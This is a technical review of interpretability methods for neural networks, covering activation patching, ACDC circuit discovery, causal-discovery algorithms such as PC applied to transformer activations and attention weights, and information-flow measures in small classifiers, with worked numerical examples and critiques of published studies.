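Two tiny transformers provided a firmer test because a compiler had built them from known programs, so the correct edges were certain. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced removed values with zeros. When it used values from corrupted prompts instead, it scored 0.68 on one and 0.20 on the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about chance. The ranking reversed on the indirect-object task, where ACDC scored 0.87 with corrupted prompts and 0.54 with zeros, measured against the manual circuit. A setting that works perfectly on a network with a known design may therefore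 be a poor choice for a trained one.

### Why spoiling and restoring give different maps

A researcher can patch in either direction. *Restoring* puts a clean value into the corrupted run, as in the three runs above, and *spoiling* puts a corrupted value into the clean run, as in path patching. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and use two logic gates to show that they are not symmetric.

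Suppose two components, A and B, are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and they feed either an AND gate or an OR gate that determines the output. With either gate, the output is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Gate | Spoil A alone | Restore A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, no change | 1 OR 0 = 1, fully restored |
| A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, fully broken | 1 AND 0 = 0, no change |

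Spoiling a component tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. Both the OR gate and the AND gate have causal edges from A and B to the output. Spoiling one component at a time misses both edges in the OR gate, where each input is sufficient but unnecessary. Restoring one at a time misses both in the AND gate, where each input is necessary but insufficient.

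Name movers and their backups behave roughly like an OR gate, and a head that needs both the current word and input from an earlier head behaves like an AND gate. Real circuits contain both kinds of gate, so a full map needs both kinds of patch.

ACDC tests edges by corrupting them, and it handles OR gates badly. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, and ACDC found only one of them. Removing the first input doesn't change the output, so ACDC discards it. The output then depends on the second input, so ACDC keeps that one. Which head it keeps is determined only by the order in which it tests them.

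Restoring a late component can also mislead, because its clean value already contains the results of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron fires when both words are present there. Spoiling identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize" even though the head is still corrupted, so someone who tried only that patch might conclude that the neuron alone produces the answer.

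Spoiling A and B together would reveal the OR gate, but testing heads in pairs is not enough if eight backups can replace three name movers.

### Values the model never produces

Every intervention replaces one value with another, and the replacement can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the question. For example, setting a constant output to 0 can disrupt later components that depend on it. Wang and colleagues found zeros unreliable for this task and used averages instead. But an average can be just as artificial, since a neuron that is always either 1 or −1 may average 0, a value it never takes.

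Values from another real prompt are safer, but some researchers instead corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of a key word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods by either swapping the second "John" for "Mary" or adding noise to it, then restoring one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, the swap detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads, but it also detected a duplicate token head that the swap missed.

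Noise also gave one head's measured effect the wrong sign, so the head appeared to harm performance. It normally attends from the second "John" back to the first, which helps the model detect the repetition. Zhang and Nanda found that this pattern had largely disappeared under noise, probably because the head reads the noisy word directly in the first layer.

The difference is larger for factual recall in a bigger model, GPT-2 XL. Earlier work had added noise to the subject of prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and found that restoring MLPs had a pronounced effect around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in another landmark instead, the peak was much less clear. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored together. Noise does not always give the sharper peak, so they do not conclude that the earlier result was an illusion.

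Patching between two prompts, even natural ones, reveals only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between them, so a component's absence from the resulting circuit may reflect the choice of prompts. Switching the opening names from "John and Mary" to "Mary and John" changes the position of the answer but not the answer, so it picks out heads that track position. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition, so it picks out heads that detect repeated names. A component that recognises that the sentence calls for a name would behave the same in all these prompts, so patching between them would miss it.

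### A patch through a dormant path

Models can spread one concept over many neurons, so researchers often patch a direction in a model's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a patch can produce the expected change in behaviour even when the model does not normally use that direction, as Lin and Liu (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*.

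Three neurons are enough to show how. Let the input be x and the output be 2 × (neuron 2) + (neuron 3).

- Neuron 1 equals x, but nothing reads it.
- Neuron 2 is always 0, although the output would respond if it changed.
- Neuron 3 equals x and does all the work.

The output therefore equals x. Suppose we run the network with x = 1 and patch in the *sum* of neurons 1 and 2 from a run with x = 3, leaving their difference at 1. The sum changes from 1 to 3, so neuron 1 becomes 2 and neuron 2 becomes 1. The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as the network gives for x = 3.

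Neuron 1 has no effect on anything, and neuron 2 never varies on real inputs, so patching either of them alone would do nothing. Patching them together changes the output because the patch uses the variation in neuron 1 to push neuron 2 to a value it never takes on real inputs, which activates a normally dormant path. By the usual standard, this patch has found where the network stores x, but its effect does not explain how the network handles any actual input. Recording the neurons' activations would have been a useful check here, since it would have shown that neuron 2 never varies.

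### Many circuits for one mechanism

If patching identified *the* circuit for a task, repeating the search should give much the same edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five models from the open Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that given A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. For each model, they ran ACDC separately on sequences of words from four frequency bands and on a mixture, three times each with fresh words, producing 75 circuits in total.

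The circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did circuits from repeated runs on the same band, so the difference may not mean that the models process rare and common words differently. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs. Even so, a circuit from one run worked almost exactly as well on another run's test data as on its own, with an accuracy ratio between 0.99 and 1.02.

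Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one frequency band to the core of edges common to all five conditions. The added edges helped with the other bands 81–97% as much as with their own, whereas edges that did something special for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, the edges present in at least three of the five conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The same procedure could detect real differences, since in small transformers trained to follow two rules that depended on different components, it found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

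The likely explanation is redundancy, as with the OR gate. When several routes can carry the same information, ACDC keeps enough of them to preserve the output, and small differences in the data determine which ones. An edge on the patching map has passed a causal test under particular conditions, but a missing edge may be a real influence that ACDC removed because another route could replace it. Counting every edge that appears only on an observational map as false would therefore judge that map too harshly.

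A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. For the shared core, this raised measured accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. Wang and colleagues used this kind of lenient scoring when they reported 87%, because they kept whole heads. Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge version of the same circuit reached a logit difference of 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. They also used fewer prompts and different replacement activations, so the stricter scoring may explain only part of the drop.

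The indirect-object task is more complex than the copying task, but Bayat Makou and colleagues cite similar findings for it. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits fall into families that differ systematically with the sentence template. The templates also vary the order of the names, so some of these differences may arise because the model has to do different things.

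### What a causal claim about a circuit assumes

Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers leave out the assumptions that would justify their causal claims. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the measure captures the behaviour of interest. They examined ten well-known papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues. None had a section setting out such assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five papers treated a score such as circuit faithfulness as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so in part.

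The underlying point is sound, because another circuit might score just as well, which adds uncertainty beyond the 13% that a faithful circuit fails to reproduce. But the audit's numbers are weaker evidence about the field than they appear, because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them. They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had a section on assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where no such section could appear. The criticism is also not quite fair to Wang and colleagues, who tested whether their circuit included everything relevant and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test.

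Joshi and colleagues make a related argument, applying to circuits their point that an intervention shows only its own effect on the prompts tested. Researchers often go further and call a circuit the key mediator of a behaviour. That claim requires ruling out the other explanations that fit the same results, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. The 75 copying circuits form one such class.

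Joshi and colleagues also consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable at present. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a named component, which another run of the same prompt can settle. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To test whether the model would have answered differently had it not *noticed the repetition*, researchers must first establish which activations amount to noticing it.

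Another response is to prove that a circuit works instead of testing it on samples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software that verifies a property for every input in a continuous region. The software can prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout the region, that it still agrees when the replaced activations vary within set limits, and that it has no unnecessary parts. Two different circuits can still satisfy the same guarantee, so a proof does not show that a circuit is unique. The experiments used vision models, not language models like GPT-2.

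Researchers can also avoid searching through thousands of edges by mapping whole layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped one layer at a time in several recent models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of a model affected later computation much less than skipping one in the first half. A model with 32 layers has only 496 pairs of layers, so researchers can test them all without pruning. But skipping a layer sets its contribution to zero, which never happens in normal use, and the resulting map cannot show which heads are responsible or what they pass on.

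## Conditional-independence graphs drawn from transformers

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Statisticians have long had algorithms that infer a causal graph from recorded data alone, by checking which variables become independent once the values of others are known. Some researchers have applied these algorithms to transformers, hoping to read causal structure directly from attention weights. But the algorithms rely on each variable having some randomness of its own, which a transformer's activations lack. At best, the resulting graphs describe the text or game that the model is reading, and they provide little information about how the model computes its answer.

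### The PC algorithm on four variables

The best-known of these algorithms is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. Suppose four variables are related as A → B → D ← C:

B = A + noise

D = B + C + noise

A, C and the two noises are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The analyst has a long recording of all four variables but does not know the equations. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, set out the steps that PC takes:

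1. Join every pair of variables, which gives six edges.
2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent. A–C and B–C go.
3. For each remaining edge, check whether the two variables become independent given one of their neighbours, then given two, and so on. A and D have a correlation of 0.5, but it falls to 0 given B, so A–D goes. Only A–B, B–D and C–D are left.
4. Look for colliders, where two arrows meet. B and C are both joined to D but not to each other, and they were independent without conditioning on D. If D caused either of them, they would normally be correlated, so both arrows must point into D.
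5. Orient any other edge that would create a new collider or a cycle if it pointed the other way. Here there is none, so A–B stays undirected.

PC cannot orient A–B because A → B → D ← C and A ← B → D ← C imply the same independences. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and PC returns the whole class.

PC also avoids the false link that partial correlation produces between two causes of the same effect. B and C have a partial correlation of −0.58 given D, but PC has already deleted the edge between them, because it deletes an edge once it finds one set of variables that makes the pair independent.

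With a limited recording, PC has to decide whether a small partial correlation r is really zero. The usual test for continuous data computes

score = √(n − k − 3) × artanh(r)

where n is the number of samples and k the number of variables held fixed. At the 5% level, PC keeps the edge if the score's size exceeds 1.96. With 100 samples and r = 0.2, the score is 1.986 when k is 1 and 1.955 when k is 4, so the same partial correlation keeps the edge in one test and deletes it in the other. A deleted edge may therefore mean only that the data were too few to detect a dependence.

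### What PC assumes

PC relies on three assumptions about how the data arose. The first is the causal Markov condition, which means that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects provide further information about it. The second is the converse, causal faithfulness (unrelated to circuit faithfulness), which means that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph. The third is that no two recorded variables share an unrecorded cause.

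Faithfulness fails when two paths cancel exactly, as in the earlier example where neuron A raises neuron C directly and lowers it through B. PC would find A and C independent and delete a real edge. Exact cancellation is unlikely in most systems, so statisticians usually assume faithfulness.

FCI, a relative of PC, drops the third assumption but still assumes faithfulness. It returns a partial ancestral graph, which can mark a link as due to a hidden common cause and puts a circle at any end of an edge that the data don't determine.

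### Why a network without noise breaks the tests

In a network without noise, faithfulness fails routinely. Suppose X → Y → Z, where Y = f(X) exactly and Z is Y plus noise. Because X determines Y, Y is independent of Z given X, and PC wrongly deletes the edge between Y and Z. PC also deletes X–Z, correctly, because X adds nothing about Z once Y is known. Z ends up with no edges, even though it is correlated with both X and Y.

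Deleting X–Z is correct only because Z does not read X directly. If Z did read X directly and f lost information, for example by rounding, PC might still detect the direct connection, since Z could depend on details of X that Y leaves out. If f were invertible instead, X and Y would carry the same information, and PC would isolate Z in this case too.

A better algorithm of the same kind would not solve this. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that when some variables determine others, generally no causal graph meets both the Markov and the faithfulness conditions. In the paper's example, X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean, and Z is Y plus noise. Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X. Any causal graph that represents both independences must leave Z unconnected to X and Y, so it cannot also represent Z's dependence on them.

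Garrabrant and colleagues propose replacing the graph with a set of independent background factors and recording which factors each variable depends on. This represents the independences correctly even for variables that are functions of others. But it does not identify which activation a later layer uses, because the joint distribution of X, Y and Z is the same whether the network computes Z from Y or recomputes the mean from X.

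*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Lippe, Cohen and Gavves, 2021) considers a random bit X₁, a copy X₂ of X₁, and a copy X₃ of X₂. Each bit determines the other two, so any pair is independent given the third. With a perfect independence test, the original PC algorithm would delete the first two edges it tested and keep the last, because neither endpoint would have another neighbour left to condition on. The surviving edge could be the false one, X₁–X₃. A newer version, which updates the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round, would delete all three edges. But if an intervention sets X₂ at random, X₃ still matches X₂ every time and matches X₁ only by chance, so X₃ must be a copy of X₂.

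Lippe and colleagues' algorithm, ENCO, uses this idea. It learns to predict each variable from observational data, then randomises the variables one at a time and favours the graph whose predictions remain most accurate. On a benchmark network of 413 variables, many of them deterministic, it made two errors on average. Lippe and colleagues point out that without assuming faithfulness or something about the form of the mechanisms, no method could recover even the undirected graph from observational data alone. ENCO's guarantee requires intervening on every variable, so using it on a transformer would save few experiments compared with patching.

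If the nodes were a transformer's complete residual streams, each of which determines everything later, PC would delete real edges just as it does in the three-variable example. If the nodes were single heads or neurons, most edges would survive the early rounds, because a few heads or neurons rarely determine another. Those edges would then disappear as the conditioning sets grew, so the map would depend largely on the set size at which the analyst stopped. The number of tests can also grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a node has, and nodes in a transformer have very many.

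### What layer order, noise and coarser variables can fix

Layer order determines the direction of edges, which observation often leaves undecided. In the four-variable example, if A belongs to an earlier layer than B, the undecided edge must be A → B, and only one graph remains. But layer order does not restore deleted edges. If Z comes after both X and Y, it could be receiving information from either.

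Adding noise to the recording would make the problem worse, because conditioning on a noisy copy of a common cause leaves a false link between its effects. Adding independent noise to each unit while the network runs is more promising. Suppose Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise, where both noise terms have variance s². Given X, the partial correlation between Y and Z is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 however small s is, so PC keeps the real edge between Y and Z.

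This works only if the analyst can remove the effect of X almost perfectly. Suppose a regression misses part of X's effect, with variance d², and two unconnected units share that part. The false correlation between them is

d² / (d² + s²)

which is 0.99 when s is a tenth of d, 0.5 when they are equal, and 0.01 when s is ten times d. Weak noise would therefore leave many false edges, while strong noise might change what the network does. Running a network with added noise is in any case an intervention. Since the experimenter knows exactly what noise went into each unit, it would be simpler to use it as an instrument, like the flickering laser in the fly proposal, and skip the independence tests.

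Noise also does not guarantee that the tests work. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) simulated networks in which every variable had its own noise and measured how strong the dependences implied by the graph were. They estimated that about half of the random networks with six sparsely connected variables had at least one such dependence with a partial correlation below 0.03, and about 80% had one below 0.1. An earlier proof for linear systems shows that the share of networks without such weak dependences shrinks exponentially as graphs become larger and denser.

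They then scored every possible graph for each of 90 five-variable networks, so the search could not miss the best-scoring one. The method recovered the correct equivalence class for 34 of the 90 networks with 2,500 samples and for 35 with 8,000. A transformer's graph is much larger, with thousands of nodes, and is about as dense as its layer order allows.

Coarser variables, such as the average activity of a layer, avoid exact determinism because they leave out detail, but the omitted detail can act as a hidden common cause. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, p and q, and the analyst records only p. A unit in the next layer computes p + q, and a unit in the layer after that computes p − q without using the first unit. Given p, each of these units determines the other, so PC draws an edge between them even though neither affects the other. Keeping both the coarse and the fine variables brings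 back exact determinism, because the fine variables determine the coarse ones, just as a list of numbers determines its mean.

Causal discovery can handle deterministic variables when there are few of them and the analyst knows which they are. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) combines recordings from several sites, such as river catchments, where the site's name determines its altitude. The algorithm first tests whether altitude affects the river, and only then whether the site's name adds any information. In a transformer, every recorded variable is a function of the prompt, so there is no small set of deterministic variables to treat separately.

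### A causal graph from one attention matrix

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, draw a different kind of graph, whose nodes are the tokens of a single input. They derive it from the attention weights in the last layer of BERT, a transformer that can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

An attention head's weights form a matrix A, in which row i shows how much token i attends to each token. The head's output is A × V, where V holds one value vector per token. If the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance between the outputs is

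C = A Aᵀ

Rohekar and colleagues compare this with a linear causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise. In that model too, the covariance is a matrix of total effects multiplied by its own transpose. They therefore treat A as the total effects and V as the noise. They turn C into partial correlations and pass these to an algorithm that, like FCI, allows for hidden common causes.

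Three tokens show what this does. Suppose the attention weights are:

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The formula gives a correlation of 0.41 between tokens 1 and 3. The correlation falls to exactly 0 given token 2, because token 3's weights on tokens 1 and 2 are half of token 2's. The algorithm therefore deletes the edge between tokens 1 and 3 and keeps 1–2 and 2–3.

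The graph describes the network incorrectly. The output at token 3 is 0.25 times the first value vector, plus 0.25 times the second, plus 0.5 times the third, so changing the first value vector changes that output directly, along the connection that the graph leaves out. Overwriting the output at token 2 has no effect on token 3, because the head computes all its outputs in parallel and nothing moves information between tokens after the last attention layer. Therefore, no edge between two of these outputs can be a causal edge inside the model.

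Rohekar and colleagues' theorem concerns the process that produced the text, and they do not present the graph as a map of information flow inside the network. The theorem states that if each training sequence came from its own causal model, and each output vector uniquely identifies its token, the true graph is among those the method returns.

Two steps in the argument are weak. The first is the use of the central limit theorem to justify treating the value vectors as uncorrelated. That theorem explains why sums of many independent terms look Gaussian, but it does not make the vectors of different tokens uncorrelated, and earlier layers have already mixed information between the tokens. The second is the observation that some linear causal model has the same covariance as the attention outputs. This is true of any covariance matrix, with the variables in any order, so it is not evidence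 that attention has learned a causal structure.

### Deleting words from reviews

The experiments test whether the graph helps explain a model's predictions. Rohekar and colleagues took a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and looked for the smallest set of words whose removal reversed the prediction. Their method uses the graph to choose candidate sets, then removes each set in turn and reruns the model. They compared it with two methods that build up a set using raw attention weights.

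For reviews of 20 tokens, the graph-based method needed 2.8 words on average, compared with 5.5 and 3.6 for the other two methods. For reviews of 60 tokens, it needed 3.5, compared with 13.1 and 6.4. In one negative review that praised the pizza, it picked out "bad" and "but", while the other methods picked "bad" together with "pizza" or "cinema".

Another test used a system that recommends films based on those a person has already watched. The graph-based sets were smaller than those from the simpler attention method in about 25% of cases, larger in 10% and the same size in the rest.

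Removing words is a real intervention, and it shows that the chosen words matter to the prediction, but it doesn't test the edges between words. A set counts as an explanation only if removing it changes the output, so the reported sets would pass even if the graph were wrong. The graph may also be only part of the reason the sets are small. The graph-based method tries sets of one word, then two, and so on, while the methods it is compared with add words one at a time and can easily include more than they need. A search through small sets in random order would have shown how much the graph contributes.

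### Othello and chess

In a board game, the rules determine which earlier moves make a later one possible, so the process behind the sequence of moves is known. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) used two GPT models that other researchers had trained to predict the next move, one on about 132,000 Othello games and the other on about 2.9 million chess games. Neither model received the rules or a picture of the board.

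GPT models attend only to earlier tokens, so any influence must run from earlier moves to later ones. The algorithm adds one move at a time and tests only the edges between the new move and earlier ones. It draws a separate graph for each head in the last layer. In one Othello game, the second move does not depend on the first, the third is legal only because of a disc that the first move flipped, and the fourth requires both of the first two. The graph that Rohekar and colleagues recovered shows exactly these links.

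They did not score the graphs by counting such matches over many games. Instead they devised a measure of how clearly an attention matrix separates dependent pairs from independent ones. Each independence test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the two moves were independent. For independent pairs, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them high entropy. For dependent pairs, they cluster near 0, which gives low entropy. The measure is the difference:

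R = entropy of p-values above the threshold − entropy of p-values below it

with the threshold at 0.01. The p-values themselves depend on a sample size, and a single attention matrix has no obvious one.

Rohekar and colleagues tested the models on games of random legal moves, which look very different from the training games because the moves aren't chosen to win. The Othello model's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. In both games, legal moves were more common when R was high. For Othello, the difference in R between legal and illegal predictions was statistically significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. When they calculated R from correlations alone, the difference was significant only at 20 moves, so the conditional tests add information beyond the attention weights.

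This link between R and legality is itself observational. Some board positions allow more legal moves, which makes a legal guess easier, and the position may also affect how the model spreads its attention. If so, the position is a common cause of high R and legal moves. The study compared games of equal length, which removes only part of this problem.

They also intervened on the model. For each game, they switched off the heads with the lowest R and had the model predict the next move, then did the same with the highest-R heads. Accuracy fell more without the high-R heads. This shows that heads with high R matter more for making legal moves, but not that the edges in their graphs are correct. R could be high for a simpler reason, such as a head attending to many moves instead of one.

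The graph's edges would not be hard to check. One could test the graph as a description of the game by changing an early move, replaying the rest and seeing which later moves become illegal. Testing it as a description of the model would mean patching the activations at an early move and seeing how the activations at later moves change. This second test would have to include the earlier layers, where much of a model's computation usually happens. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, for example, every head that feeds the name movers must be in an earlier layer than they are, so a graph of the last layer alone would miss them all.

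Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that attention captures only associations, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, and that inferring causal relations requires further assumptions, including faithfulness. Here faithfulness has to hold for the process that generates the moves, which may be random, and not for the deterministic network. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it also confirms that the graph describes the game rather than the network. The method still improves on reading attention weights directly as influence, because it can recognise when two tokens are linked only through a third.

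### Relations between concepts

Graphs of tokens do not show how the concepts inside a model relate to one another. Researchers often extract concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct each activation vector by combining a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, but the autoencoder does not model how one feature affects another.

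Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, add these relations. They treat the activations of one layer at token t as a linear mixture of hidden concepts z(t), which follow

z(t) = B z(t−1) + M z(t) + noise

The matrix B holds delayed relations, in which a concept at one token affects a concept at the next, and the model can include longer delays. M holds relations between concepts at the same token, such as a tendency to appear together or to exclude each other. The training objective penalizes reconstruction error, large noise terms and non-zero entries in B and M.

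The method's main advantage is that its concepts are provably identifiable. Under certain assumptions, any two models of this kind that fit the data perfectly with as few relations as possible must contain the same concepts, apart from their order and scale. With one more assumption, they must also contain the same causal graph. Standard sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee. The new method can also handle thousands of concepts, whereas earlier methods with similar guarantees could handle at most a few hundred.

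The guarantee requires every combination of concept values to be possible, with probabilities that vary smoothly. The relations must also be sparse, and two concepts linked within a token must have different causes at earlier tokens. Above all, the noise in each concept must be independent of the noise in the others. Song and colleagues model this noise with a sharply peaked Laplace distribution because Gaussian noise of equal size is distributed the same way in every direction. With such Gaussian noise, the method could not use the noise to identify which directions in the activations are the concepts.

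The independence assumption is hard to defend for a language model. The "noise" at a token is whatever the earlier concepts did not predict, and most of it comes from the new word. A word like "Paris" introduces the concepts of a city, France and a proper name together. The word is a common cause of all three, so a model that assumes independent noise can represent their correlation only through entries in M.

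Neither kind of relation can be a causal edge within the layer the concepts come from. Changing a layer's activations at one token affects only later layers, not the same layer's activations at the next token. The concepts at a single token are parts of one vector, and overwriting one part leaves the others unchanged. A large entry in B may reflect a real influence through earlier layers, or just that "York" often follows "New".

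Song and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with known relations and on a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and they report meaningful relations between concepts in real language models. None of the five claims their experiments were designed to test concerns how changing one concept affects another. An experimenter could test this by adding a concept to the activations at an early token in an earlier layer and measuring whether the concepts that B links to it change at later tokens.

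## Tracking information about one variable in classifiers and language models

An edge on most of the maps so far means that two parts are linked, regardless of what information passes between them. A researcher may want to know only, for example, where a network that predicts people's incomes carries information about their sex. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) proposed an observational measure for such questions called M-information flow, where M, the message, is the variable of interest. They proved that the resulting map contains an unbroken path from the input to any output that depends on M. A later experiment tested whether the map also predicts the effect of deleting an edge.

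### Why one edge cannot be judged alone

Venkatesh and colleagues model a network as nodes that send values along edges in steps. In a feedforward network, each step is a layer. Each node computes what it sends from what it receives, and may add randomness. The variable being tracked, M, enters only at the first step, so if no edge carries information about M at one step, no edge should carry any at a later step. They used this requirement to reject several definitions of information flow.

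The simplest definition counts an edge if its value has positive mutual information with M. It fails for the same reason that transfer entropy failed on XOR. Let M and Z be independent coin flips, and suppose that one edge carries M XOR Z and another carries Z. Neither value alone tells anything about M, but a node that receives both can XOR them and recover M exactly. By the simple definition, the message has vanished and then reappeared. Conditioning on the other edge reveals it:

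I(M; M XOR Z | Z) = 1 bit

Conditioning on one other edge is not always enough, because the network could hide M behind two coin flips and send each along its own edge. Conditioning on all the other edges at once fails if the network sends every value twice, since an edge adds nothing to its own duplicate. The definition that works says that an edge carries information about M if

I(M; edge | some set of other edges) > 0

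for at least one set of edges from the same step. The set can be empty, which covers ordinary dependence.

### The unbroken path

With this definition, if what a node sends out depends on M, there is a path from the input to that node on which every edge carries information about M. Suppose there were no such path. The nodes could then be divided into two groups, the first containing the input and the second containing the node in question, so that no edge from the first group to the second carries information about M. The earliest nodes in the second group receive values only from the first group. These values carry no information about M, even when combined, so what the earliest nodes send is independent of M. Later nodes in the second group combine such values with more values from the first group, which still add no information about M. Repeating this argument for each later node shows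 that what the node in question sends cannot depend on M.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the map includes edges that M does not influence. In the XOR example, it includes the edge carrying Z, although a node generated Z independently of M. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan. No observational measure can exclude this edge and keep the one carrying M XOR Z, because the two variables are statistically interchangeable. Each is a coin flip that reveals M only when combined with the other. An intervention distinguishes them, because flipping M changes M XOR Z but not Z.

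The guarantee also requires recording every edge. If Z passes through an unrecorded node, the path can break. The gap is sometimes detectable, because the recorded values at one step contain information about M that those at the previous step lacked. But if the hidden node sends a duplicate of a recorded value, the recording can look complete even though deleting the hidden edge would change the output.

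Finding the edges also takes a lot of computation. A fully connected network of N nodes has N² edges at each step, and so 2^(N²) sets to condition on. Six nodes give about 69 billion sets, and Venkatesh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six nodes. Known wiring reduces the number of sets. They cite an 11-node map of the brain's reward network that has 17 connections instead of the possible 121.

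Their comparison with Granger causality shows how tracking a message differs from measuring influence. Alice wants to send Bob a number over a noisy line, and Bob can reply over a perfect one. Bob replies with an estimate of the number, Alice sends back the error in that estimate, and Bob uses it to improve the next one. The message travels from Alice to Bob, but the Granger value is finite in that direction and infinite in the other, because each value Alice sends follows exactly from the previous one and Bob's replies. This is reasonable as a measure of influence, since changing Bob's reply would change what Alice sends next, but it doesn't reveal who started with the number. M-information flow is present in both directions, but its size falls over time on Alice's edges and rises on Bob's as the estimate improves.

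### Deleting edges in small classifiers

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested the measure on trained networks. They followed two messages: the label the network should predict, and a protected attribute, such as sex, that its output should not reveal. All the edges leaving a neuron carry the same activation, so the researchers first computed a flow for each neuron, conditioning on whichever set of other neurons in the layer gave the largest value. They then multiplied this flow by the size of each outgoing weight to get a flow for each edge, a step they describe as heuristic.

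They estimated the information with classifiers, much as other researchers use probes. If a classifier guesses a balanced yes-or-no variable from some activations with accuracy a, the activations contain at least

1 − H(a) bits

where H(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. An accuracy of 90% implies at least 0.53 bits, and 50% implies nothing. Conditional information is the difference between two such estimates. If two neurons together allow 90% accuracy and the second alone allows 75%, the first adds about 0.53 − 0.19 = 0.34 bits.

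Each estimate is a lower bound, but the difference between them can be too high, because a classifier that misses information in the second neuron makes the first seem to add more than it does. A linear classifier can't decode XOR and did very poorly on the team's synthetic data, so they used a nonlinear one there.

The synthetic data had three features, two of which helped predict the label for only one of the two groups. The network had three inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and two outputs, which makes 15 edges. Venkatesh and colleagues trained it from 100 random starting points. In each trained network, they deleted each edge separately and measured the change in accuracy and in bias, meaning how well the network's output reveals the attribute.

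They repeated the experiment on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and the protected attribute was sex. They also used images of four handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with odd or even as the attribute, and a network with five hidden layers of six neurons.

The table gives the correlation between an edge's flow and the accuracy or bias lost when the edge was deleted. Each list runs from the earliest layer of edges to the last. For the digits, the edges from the input were left out.

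| Data and network | Label flow and lost accuracy | Attribute flow and lost bias |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.52, 0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers | 0.57, 0.51, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.10 |
| Digits, five hidden layers | 0.12, 0.19, 0.11, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04, −0.03, −0.12 |

The best correlation, 0.77, means that flow accounts for about 59% of the variation in lost accuracy. It accounts for only 12% in the first layer on the synthetic data. The correlation is weak for the last layer in every case, probably because the two outputs carry the same information, so deleting an edge to one leaves the other unaffected.

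On the digits, flow never accounted for more than 4% of the variation, and last-layer edges with more attribute flow tended to matter less for bias. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single edge has little effect in a larger network. That is plausible, but the results could also come from their switch to a faster, correlation-based estimate of information, which had behaved erratically on the synthetic data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

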